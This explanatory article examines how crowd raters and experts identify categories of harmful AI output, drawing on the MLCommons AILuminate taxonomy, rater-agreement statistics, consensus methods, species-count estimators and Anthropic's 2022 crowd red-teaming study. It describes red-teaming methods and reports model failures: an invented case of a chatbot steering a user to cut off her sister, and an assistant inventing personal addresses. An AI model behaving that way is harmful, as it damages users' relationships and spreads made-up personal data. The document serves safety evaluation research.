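# Crowdsourced and Expert Identification of Harmful AI Output Categories

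## What it means to identify a category of harmful output

A category of harmful output is a named class of AI model outputs that can harm someone, defined clearly enough that other people can sort new cases into it. Developers of chatbots and other generative models keep organised lists of these categories, called taxonomies, and test their models against them. Most of these lists are written by domain experts, who have training or professional experience in the relevant subject. Crowd raters are people who judge or provoke AI outputs but were not selected for such expertise. Some are paid through online platforms, and others volunteer. Crowdsourced identification means giving crowd raters part of the experts' job. It matters because testers rarely write tests for harms that are missing from the list.

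In an invented example, a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot to help her write the messages. Each draft is polite and reasonable on its own, but the chatbot has only her side of the story. Over two months the drafts grow colder, until one proposes that she break off contact, and she does. She complains to the developer that the chatbot made her lose her sister. The developer uses the list of harms behind AILuminate, a public safety test for chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the list's twelve categories, and the complaint fits none of them. Nobody committed or encouraged a crime. The drafts were not defamatory, because they made no false statement that could injure the sister's reputation. The specialised advice category covers only financial, medical, legal and electoral matters. MLCommons, the consortium of companies and academics that runs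 the test, deliberately leaves out hazards that build up over a long context or repeated interactions.

### Four tasks that pass under one name

People speak of "finding harms" when they mean any of four jobs: eliciting, labelling, describing and defining. The jobs ask for different abilities.

Eliciting means getting a model to produce a harmful output, and an organised attempt to do this is called red-teaming. The US military used "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security adopted the term for testers who think like an attacker. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, quote the US executive order on AI then in force, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They point out that this definition doesn't specify which flaws to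 look for or who should look for them. In the six exercises they studied, the teams were hand-picked experts, crowds from work platforms or live events, or language models set to attack themselves. The crowds worked under time limits, and some members kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, and harms that take more effort to elicit may have gone untested.

Anyone who can type can try to elicit harmful outputs, and a large collection of them may not contain a single new category. Anthropic's public dataset of 38,961 red-team attacks came from this kind of work. Another dataset came from a 2026 contest on Zindi, a data-science platform, where 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave in eight African languages. The organisers kept 4,216 as valid tests. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*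 (2026), the largest groups were harmful instructions, illegal activity, misinformation and cybersecurity, all familiar categories. The participants clearly added the languages and the local setting. The contest also invited data scientists, so its participants had more technical skill than most crowds.

Labelling means sorting outputs into categories that somebody else has already fixed. A careful reader with good instructions can do much of it. AILuminate's human raters need only decide whether a response breaks any of the rules, without choosing which one. Written guidance settles many of the awkward cases by instructing raters to judge the response rather than the prompt, set aside personal beliefs, and allow a character in a story to say things the chatbot itself should not. Some labels need an expert. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that MLCommons brought in Brainstorm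 Solutions, a company with roots in a Stanford psychiatry laboratory, for answers about suicide and self-harm because the average rater may not notice what is unacceptable in them. Chemistry is even harder for an outsider, because someone who doesn't know what a synthesis step is for can't judge how dangerous it is to explain. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that can be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators at doctoral level reviewed them.

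Describing means putting into words a harm that is not on the list. The woman in the example did this. She didn't need to know about taxonomies, and she had two months of messages that no expert had seen. People who grieve over a discontinued AI companion are in a similar position. People without expertise can plausibly describe harms from their own lives as well as experts can, or better. However, most of their descriptions will be stories that don't separate the harm from its cause and the blame for it, and a single story doesn't show whether the same thing happens to anyone else.

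Defining means turning such stories into a category that other people can apply. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives each category it tests an explanation, subcategories, a statement of what falls outside it, and rules for conflicts with neighbouring categories. Violence against oneself goes under suicide and self-harm rather than violent crimes. Rape goes under sex-related crimes rather than violent crimes, unless the victim is under 18, when it goes under child sexual exploitation. Writing such rules requires knowing the whole list of categories. Of the four jobs, a person without expertise is least likely to manage this one alone, though a group might well sort the stories by type or suggest names for an expert to refine.

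### How experts build a taxonomy

MLCommons, known for its speed tests of AI systems, set up a working group on safety at the end of 2023. A few members wrote the first taxonomy over ten weeks, with comments from weekly meetings that typically drew more than 100 people. They read more than 25 existing taxonomies, over 50 datasets for safety testing, over 50 research and policy papers, and the community guidelines of at least ten industry teams that moderate online content. They also interviewed twelve civil society experts from outside the group. Then they wrote and reviewed prompts for the draft categories and used them to correct the definitions.

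A category had priority if the harm was widely recognised across the world as illegal, or if it posed a heightened risk to society or to individuals. These are sensible conditions for a minimum standard. A quarrel between sisters would have been unlikely to meet any of them, since it breaks no law and the damage in each case is small and private.

Vidgen and colleagues compared their finished list with 17 others and reported that the categories were similar. This is reassuring if the earlier lists were right, but a taxonomy drawn largely from other taxonomies will tend to inherit whatever they all left out. Agreement among lists that share sources is also weaker evidence than agreement among lists drawn up independently. Consultation was the step most likely to bring in outside views, but it consisted of twelve interviews with experts. Anyone could join the working group, yet Ghosh and colleagues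 describe its members as mainly researchers and engineers.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, object to general lists on different grounds. They accept that such lists are a necessary start, and find that those for AI cover roughly seven types of risk, among them hate speech and exclusion, misinformation, malicious use, and harms from the way people interact with computers. But they argue that the same word means different things in different settings. Schools accept more surveillance by teachers than the rest of society would, and share sensitive information about pupils with parents and pastoral staff. They also value a pupil's freedom to make mistakes in front of others without lasting consequences. A privacy category written for the general public would therefore include some things that are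 normal in a school and miss others that matter there. Kennedy and Vargas Campos propose "vernacularization", in which the people in a setting rework the general list in their own terms. They argue from anthropology and run no experiment, so their paper gives a reason to ask teachers and pupils to identify harms but does not show how well they would do it.

### The MLCommons list from 2024 to 2026

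Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, released in 2024, had thirteen categories. MLCommons calls them hazard categories because a text is a possible source of harm, not yet the harm itself. Seven had tests: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The other six were listed but had no prompts: specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

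Version 1.0 has twelve categories, one fewer than version 0.5, because elections became part of specialised advice. All twelve have prompts, with 1,000 each in a practice set and another 1,000 each in a hidden set that MLCommons uses for official grades. Version 1.0 added no new categories, but it did add some material within existing ones. It gives hacking as an example of a non-violent crime, for instance, while hacking does not appear in any of the six subcategories under that heading in version 0.5.

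Later work extended AILuminate to more languages but kept the twelve categories. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025), and in May MLCommons (2025) announced trial results in Chinese and plans for Hindi. A draft test for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, uses the same categories. The working group has looked into adding bias, but the benchmark's current description still gives it as an example of something that a single question and answer cannot test.

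The nearest thing to a new set of harms is a separate document, a first draft that MLCommons published on 1 October 2026. It describes 25 kinds of mishandling of personal information by AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf in email, calendars and other software. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft is open for comment and that MLCommons aims to have tests based on it in 2027. The draft has nineteen named authors and, by much the same method as in 2024, builds on earlier frameworks, including the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy and two documents from the US standards institute NIST.

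### When a category counts as new

A proposed category is new, for testing models, if it is not on the list, is not a subtype of something already there, and helps someone write test prompts they would not otherwise have written. The complaint about the sister can meet all three conditions. As a draft category, it might read: "over several exchanges, the model treats the user's account of an absent person as established fact and encourages growing hostility towards that person."

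It is easy to check whether a proposed category is missing from a list, but the result depends entirely on which list is used. AILuminate has no such entry. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers categories from many published frameworks, and its *Repository Update* (2025) reports more than 1,700 coded risks, after about 200 were added in one revision. A proposed category is far less likely to be missing from 1,700 entries than from twelve, so a claim that a crowd found something new means little unless the researcher names the list.

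Most arguments will start over the subtype condition, because a broad enough heading can cover any harm. Under the seven general types that Kennedy and Vargas Campos describe, the sister's case could count as one more harm from interaction between people and computers. The closest candidate in AILuminate is non-violent crimes, whose examples include psychological abuse, but a cool, civil message to a relative is not psychological abuse. The agent draft shows why raters should go by a category's definition, not its heading. All 25 of its risks are privacy harms by name, and AILuminate has a privacy category, but that category concerns private information in the model's response. A rater who applied the definition faithfully would not flag an agent that passes a user's calendar to another program while showing her a harmless answer.

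The hardest condition for the sister's case to meet is usefulness for writing prompts. A tester could type, "My sister forgot my birthday again, help me tell her how I feel", and get a good reply, but one reply doesn't show whether the model will inflame the quarrel. With a script of ten exchanges, the tester can report a new grievance each time, never give the sister's side, and record whether the model asks for it or proposes breaking off contact. The category is therefore new relative to AILuminate, but useful only to someone willing to test whole conversations. A vaguer version, such as "the chatbot damages relationships", would also be absent from AILuminate's list, but a tester could not write a prompt from it.

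### Reliability and validity

Once a category exists, several raters have to apply it. Reliability is the degree to which they give the same answer, and validity is the degree to which that answer is right. Researchers usually measure validity against a reference label, which typically comes from experts.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose two raters read the same 100 outputs and each flags 10 as harmful, but only 5 of the flagged outputs are the same. The raters agree on 90% of the outputs, even though each flagged only half of the outputs the other did.

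| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 outputs, or 90%. Yet two people who flagged 10 outputs each at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag a given output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

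κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same 90% agreement would give a much higher kappa if harm were common. If each rater had flagged half the outputs, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa does not measure whether raters are right. Suppose the two raters now flag exactly the same 10 outputs, so that their kappa is 1. A psychiatrist who reads the same 100 outputs also flags 10, but only 2 of these are among the raters' 10. The raters agree with the psychiatrist on 84 outputs, barely more than the 82 expected by chance, and kappa between them and the psychiatrist is about 0.11. The raters' labels are therefore nearly useless for identifying the outputs the psychiatrist would flag, even though the raters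 agree perfectly with each other.

Rules that raise reliability can leave this kind of error uncorrected. AILuminate's raters judge medical, legal, financial and electoral answers by whether they contain advice and whether they carry a disclaimer, and are instructed not to check accuracy. People without medical training can follow that rule and will probably agree with one another, but an answer that gives a wrong dose with a disclaimer still passes as acceptable specialised advice.

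A newly described harm usually has no reference label. Experts can say afterwards whether the proposal makes sense to them, but if they left the harm off the list because they had never encountered it, their first reaction is a doubtful standard for judging the person who proposed it.

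## When many non-experts can match an expert in theory

When researchers have no expert answer to check a proposed harm against, they often have to rely on the crowd's own answers. They combine these using a consensus rule, a procedure that turns several raters' answers into one. The most familiar is the majority vote. Its mathematics gives exact conditions under which a group of non-experts can match an expert, and also explains why a group's final answer can leave out a new harm that some members noticed.

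### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785, in his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his two premises in modern terms. The voters are independent, so one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. They are also competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. If both premises hold, the majority's probability of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

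Suppose five raters judge whether an output is harmful, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

P = (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four raters are right. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 32%, so the majority is right less often than any single rater.

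| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 68% | 85% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

A group can match an expert whom none of its members could match alone. Nine independent raters who are each right 70% of the time match one expert who is right 90% of the time. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, it takes about 40 of them.

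Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of competence when harm is rare. Suppose a tenth of outputs are harmful, and each rater passes 95% of the harmless ones but catches only 40% of the harmful ones. Each rater is right about 90% of the time, which seems to satisfy the premise. Yet a majority of five catches only 32% of the harmful outputs, and a majority of 25 only 15%. A stricter version of the theorem, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this by requiring voters to be right more than half the time whatever the facts are, so jurors must meet that standard for guilty defendants as well as for innocent ones.

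The theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. That answer can be a fact of nature or depend on a standard people have already agreed on. In labelling, the category's written definition can supply that standard. If raters are asked only whether an output is "harmful", one may judge whether it breaks a law and another whether it would upset him, and counting their votes won't produce a right answer to either question. In open proposal, where people describe a harm in their own words with no list to choose from, they have not yet agreed on a standard.

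### Shared errors

Keeping raters apart stops them from copying each other, but their errors can still fail to be independent because the same things influence all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. Crowd raters on one project usually read the same instructions and may see the same short excerpt from a conversation. For example, raters who follow AILuminate's instruction not to check the accuracy of medical answers will all pass the same wrong answers.

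A simple formula shows how much this costs. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The average of n ratings is then only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ratings:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from adding up variances. Each rater contributes variance to the total, and each rater's pairing with each other rater adds r times that amount. With 25 raters and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 25 / 8.2, or about three. As the crowd grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, here 3.3, so a thousand more raters would barely increase it.

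If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 independent raters would be right 98% of the time, compared with 78% for three. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes, but a crowd with this much shared error is still unlikely to match the 90% expert at any size. Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly when the sources' errors are positively related. A few raters who work from different information may be worth more than many raters from the same pool.

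Correlation also hides where the errors fall. Suppose nine outputs in ten are straightforward, and each rater is right about them 75% of the time. The tenth is misleading, and each rater is right about it only 25% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, as in the first example, but a majority of five is now right 82% of the time, and no crowd, however large, gets above 90%. Adding raters lowers accuracy on the misleading outputs, from 25% for one rater to 10% for a majority of five and about 0.3% for a majority of 25. In a large crowd, about three quarters of the raters agree on either kind of output, wrongly on the misleading ones, so a developer can't use the size of the majority to tell the two kinds apart.

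### Why a majority vote loses new harms

Raters who label outputs are given a question, but to discover a harm they have to think of the question themselves. Suppose five people read the whole conversation in which a chatbot turned a woman against her sister, and each has a probability of 0.2 of noticing, without a hint, that the drafts grew more hostile. The probability that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, while the probability that a majority notices is only about 6%. With 25 readers, the first probability rises to 99.6% and the second falls below 0.1%. One should expect a low rate of noticing here, since a harm that most people spot at once would probably be on the list already.

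Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found the same pattern in real judgements. They asked 20 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a group of art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. In much the same way, people who assume that most chatbot replies are fine would outvote a colleague who had noticed a problem with one.

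The obvious remedy is to accept every report, and its cost is false alarms. Suppose that 10 outputs in 1,000 contain the new harm, that raters notice it with probability 0.2 as before, and that each rater also reports a harmless output by mistake 5% of the time. If the raters are independent, the expected results are:

| Consensus rule | Harmful outputs found, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
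| 5 raters, any report | 6.7 | 224 |
| 5 raters, at least two reports | 2.6 | 22 |
| 5 raters, majority | 0.6 | 1 |
| 25 raters, any report | 10.0 | 715 |
| 25 raters, at least four reports | 7.7 | 34 |
| 25 raters, majority | below 0.1 | 0 |

With five raters and the any-report rule, about 97% of the flagged outputs are false alarms, so the flags would be a very poor measure of how often a model produces harmful outputs. They are quite good for choosing what an expert should read, because she reads about 230 outputs instead of 1,000 and still sees two thirds of the harmful ones. With 25 raters and a threshold of four reports, she sees more of the harmful outputs and far fewer harmless ones. Four in 25 is 16%, which lies between the 5% chance that a rater flags a harmless output and the 20% chance that a rater notices a harmful one. A majority vote fails because its 50% threshold is far above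 both.

A developer needs to know both rates to choose a good threshold, and nobody knows them for a harm that nobody has described. Someone must also recognise that four reports in different words concern the same thing. It is therefore safer to treat a single report as a candidate and ask fresh raters directly whether the chatbot encourages growing hostility towards the absent person. Raters who would never have thought of that question may still answer it well, and a majority vote on their answers is then reasonable.

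Discussion before the vote can have some of the same benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a sharing of sources, so that each person's vote rests on more information. The one reader who noticed the change of tone can point it out to the other four. But their votes will then be more alike, so five agreeing votes are weaker evidence after a discussion than if the readers had never spoken.

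### Estimating each rater's error rates

A plain vote also gives every rater equal weight, regardless of skill. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes alongside four raters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the five is right about 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. An organiser who knew everyone's error rates could give the expert's vote more weight, but measuring those rates normally requires reference labels.

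Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to do without them. They were working on patient records, where a doctor can misrecord an answer and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the true answers and the error rates together. Applied to harmful outputs, it runs as follows:

1. For each output, take the share of raters who flagged it as a first estimate of the probability that it is harmful.
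2. Treat those estimates as provisionally true. Work out how often each rater flags outputs that are probably harmful and how often she flags outputs that are probably harmless, along with the overall share of harmful outputs.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability for each output, so that raters who make fewer errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

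The data-labelling company Toloka calls the second step the M-step (maximisation) and the third the E-step (expectation) in *DawidSkene*, the manual for its version of the method. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

An example shows how one rater can outweigh two. Suppose the method has estimated that 20% of outputs are harmful. Ana flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. Ben and Carl each flag 50% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. Ana now flags an output that Ben and Carl pass. The odds that it is harmful are the starting odds multiplied by one ratio for each rater, which compares how probable that rater's answer would be if the output were harmful and if it were harmless:

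odds = (0.20/0.80) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.50/0.90) × (0.50/0.90) ≈ 1.39

Odds of 1.39 to 1 correspond to a probability of 58%. A majority vote would have passed the output by two to one.

The method relies on the raters' agreement as its only source of truth. If every inferred label were reversed, and every error rate with it, the model would fit the data equally well. Starting from the raters' votes picks one of these two solutions by assuming that most raters are better than chance. The basic model also assumes that raters err independently, given the true answer. If they share a mistake, the method will tend to treat the mistake as the true answer and lower its estimate of the accuracy of the one rater who disagreed. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticise the model for ignoring differences between items, and add terms for how difficult an item is,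 how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easy it is to guess. These additions address one source of shared error, since a difficult output tends to mislead many people.

The method does not work for open proposals. The guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, describes the model's data as ratings that each take one of K categories, and K is fixed before the analysis starts, so a rater cannot record a harm that is not on the list. Adding an "other" category only partly solves the problem, because ten people who choose "other" may have ten different harms in mind. If a perceptive rater is the only person who recognises a harm, the method could also treat her reports as false alarms and give her less weight.

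### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues wanted a method that could recover knowledge held by a minority, even from a single question. As an example, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state. Those who said no were more likely to know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since both groups were about equally confident.

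In this method, each person answers yes or no and then predicts what percentage of the others will answer yes. The organiser averages the predictions and chooses whichever answer got more votes than people predicted. Those who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual yes vote, which made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

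An idealised case shows why this works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two percentages but don't know which case is real, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, which is a majority but lower than the average prediction. That makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, because more people chose it than predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that with ideal respondents the surprisingly popular answer is always the best one given the group's evidence, though it can still be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

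Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, but the gain depended heavily on the task and the participants. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals, which the researchers put to students and other members of MIT and Princeton, and by 14% on general knowledge questions, which they put to 39 people on the paid platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The method behaves much like a majority vote when the predicted vote is near 50%. Predictions fell between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. The 14% figure is probably more relevant here because Mechanical Turk is the setting closest to paid safety labelling, although it comes from a small test unrelated to harm.

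The method looks promising for a suspected harm that someone has already described, because it doesn't need a reference label or a long record of each rater's work. In the art study, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Rarely noticed harms require this kind of adjustment. Suppose 30% of raters say that a chatbot encouraged hostility towards an absent relative, but raters predicted, on average, that only 15% would say so. The method would answer yes, although most raters said no. On contested subjects, raters could cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers.

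The method doesn't work with open proposals because respondents must know the possible answers. People can't predict how many others will mention a harm that has never occurred to them, and asking for the prediction reveals the harm. If the organiser instead counted every unmentioned harm as a prediction of zero, a single mention would exceed the prediction, so every odd complaint would be surprisingly popular. The method would then become the any-report rule, with all its false alarms.

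### Estimating what nobody has reported

None of these rules shows whether a crowd has found all the categories. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because a forest survey never records every one. Developers can apply ecologists' methods to harm reports once someone has sorted the reports into categories. Suppose a developer has 1,000 reports in 40 categories. Twelve categories appear in only one report each, and six appear in exactly two.

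Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gave a formula for the chance that the next observation belongs to a species not seen before, and credited Alan Turing with the central idea. The chance is approximately the number of species seen once divided by the total number of observations:

chance that the next report is in a new category ≈ 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

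To see why, suppose the 1,000 reports had arrived in a different order, so that any of them could have come last. Twelve were the only report in their category, and each of those would have looked new if it had arrived last. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives the formula by assuming that each category has a fixed probability of turning up in any given report. Good noted that the estimate is more dependable when many species appear only once. Here only 12 categories did, and chance could easily have produced 8 or 16.

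The second estimate concerns the number of missing categories. The statistician Anne Chao proposed it in 1984, in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, and it is now called Chao1:

minimum number of categories = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

This estimate depends almost entirely on the rare categories, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, because a common category would have turned up anyway. If all the rare categories were equally likely and each turned up once per 1,000 reports on average, we would expect twice as many categories with one report as with two, and as many with none as with one. In the data, 12 categories have one report and 6 have two, so about 12 should have none. The two estimates are also consistent, because 12 missing categories that each account for one report in 1,000 would make up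 1.2% of all reports.

The estimate of 52 is a minimum because more categories will usually be missing if the rare ones are not equally likely. A 2025 review, *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, reports that Chao proved this for large samples. It also gives a corrected version that works even when no category appears exactly twice, and which gives about 49 here. *Saved in translation* applies Chao1 to medieval French and Dutch literature, and argues for a reliable minimum over an inaccurate estimate of the total. A developer deciding whether to keep collecting reports should probably likewise treat 52 as a reason to continue, without planning for exactly 12 more discoveries.

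Harm reports don't fit some of the assumptions well. Good's formula needs a random sample, but people choose what to report, and one news story can bring in fifty complaints about the same thing. It also needs the population to stay the same, but a model update can change it overnight. Both estimates also depend on correct sorting. Suppose six of the twelve categories with a single report are familiar harms described in unusual words, and belong in existing large categories. The developer then has 34 categories, the chance of a new one falls to 0.6%, and the Chao1 minimum falls from 52 to 37. Biologists who identify microbes from DNA have the same problem, since a reading error can look like a species seen once. The study of sequencing errors proposes a way to estimate the true number of such species instead of relying on the raw count.

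The estimates also cover only harms that this crowd could have reported. If nobody in the crowd can recognise a dangerous step in a chemical synthesis, nobody will report it, and neither formula will count it as missing. Neither formula accounts for severity. Stopping when the next report has a 1.2% chance of being new may be reasonable if the missing harms are minor annoyances, but may be a bad decision if a single case could kill someone.

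## What crowds found when asked to red-team freely

Red-teaming exercises give some idea of which harms a crowd can report and which it leaves out. Several organisers have asked large crowds to make a model misbehave, mostly letting participants choose which harms to pursue. The crowds produced tens of thousands of attempts but few new harm categories, and researchers named those categories after reading what participants had written.

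### Anthropic's 2022 exercise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, collected the data for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) between November 2021 and June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

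Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Before starting, the worker briefly described the plan. After every message the assistant gave two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Most conversations had four exchanges or fewer, and at the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The instructions gave a few example topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Anthropic did not define "harmful" because it considered the concept too complex and subjective, and let the workers decide through their choices between replies.

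The workers carried out 38,961 attacks, each a whole conversation. About 80% came from roughly 50 people, an average of more than 600 conversations each. Some workers reused one sentence pattern and changed a word or two, because the platform paid by the task and this was quicker than thinking of something new. The crowd therefore had far fewer different ideas than the number of attacks suggests.

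The crowd was also unrepresentative of the US population in age and education. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was between 18 and 24 and only two were 65 or older. About two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. Few workers would have been in a position to notice harms that mainly affect students or retired people.

Anthropic's staff used a model's internal representation of each conversation to map similar ones close together, then read and named the clusters to see what the workers had tried. In many attacks, workers tried to get discriminatory or offensive language, or advice on committing violence, and the attempts to get advice on violence succeeded more often. The staff were more surprised by a small cluster of subtle misinformation and another about animal abuse. In a further 916 attacks, workers tried to extract personal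 information such as addresses and social security numbers. The assistant invented at least some of the addresses it gave.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Anthropic then had other crowdworkers, all from Upwork, review a random sample of 1,000 attacks, 500 on each of two versions of its largest model. Three reviewers read each transcript. Anthropic had not selected the reviewers for expertise in any of the subjects.

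The workers had chosen their harms fairly freely, but the annotators sorted the transcripts using a fixed list of 20 topic tags, with up to two tags per transcript. Anthropic's staff had compiled the list from two published taxonomies, industry guidelines for content moderation, and the 100 most harmful conversations in the new data. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying and harassment.

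Among these five, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour had a relatively high success rate. Some of that behaviour, such as lying that breaks no law, has no obvious place among the twelve categories of the later AILuminate standard, and the crowd's attacks support testing for it. But the crowd didn't discover the category, since it was already on the list staff gave the annotators.

The annotators also often used the tag "Other". Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed list is unlikely to be complete. That is plausible, but the tag could equally cover conversations that were confusing or had no harmful aim. The team did not reread and sort those transcripts to find out whether they contained a new category. The tags also recorded what the attacker was trying to elicit, so they might not show harmful things the assistant did that the attacker had not intended.

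The annotators also rated the success of each attack on the workers' own scale, and the team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The calculation starts with the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer for each transcript. Four raters make six pairs, so if three raters agree and the fourth differs, three of the six pairs agree. Observed agreement is the average of this share across all transcripts. Chance agreement depends on how often the raters as a group used each answer, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

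| Raters compared | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three annotators | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three annotators | successful (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three annotators only | successful (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

The first figure overstates the disagreement, because Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a mismatch as a 0 and a 4. Reducing the scale to two answers removes the small differences. Leaving out the attackers raises agreement again, perhaps because they were judging their own work and knew what they had been aiming for.

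Even the higher figures leave a good deal of disagreement about whether an attack had worked. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. If the raters in the sample rated attacks as successful equally often, chance agreement would be 0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 0.545, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that 0.545 + 0.49 × 0.455 ≈ 77% of pairs agreed. Because these figures concern success, they don't show whether two annotators would have put the same transcript in the same harm category.

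### What the crowd missed

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic saw nobody ask for a harmful program in nearly 39,000 attacks, although the assistant could write programs because its training data included Python code. They thought that domain experts might have tried this, and that a line in the instructions could have prompted the crowd to do so. They had kept the instructions short to encourage creativity, and wrote that they did not know how to balance that against more specific guidance.

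This gap would be less likely today, since most people who use chatbots now know that they can write code. But it arose because people don't test abilities they don't know a model has, which is still true, and they are least likely to know about new ones. More workers from the same pool would probably not have helped much.

Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found a successful class of attack that does not appear in the public dataset. This new method produced a familiar kind of offensive text. The comparison therefore shows that insiders knew the models' weaknesses better than the crowd did, but it provides little evidence about who is better at recognising new kinds of harm.

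The domain experts OpenAI picked to test DALL·E 2, an image generator, reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category that Ganguli and colleagues say their own exercise neither found nor considered. Expertise may explain the difference, but so may the product, since a copied cartoon character is easier to notice in a picture than a copied passage is in a chat.

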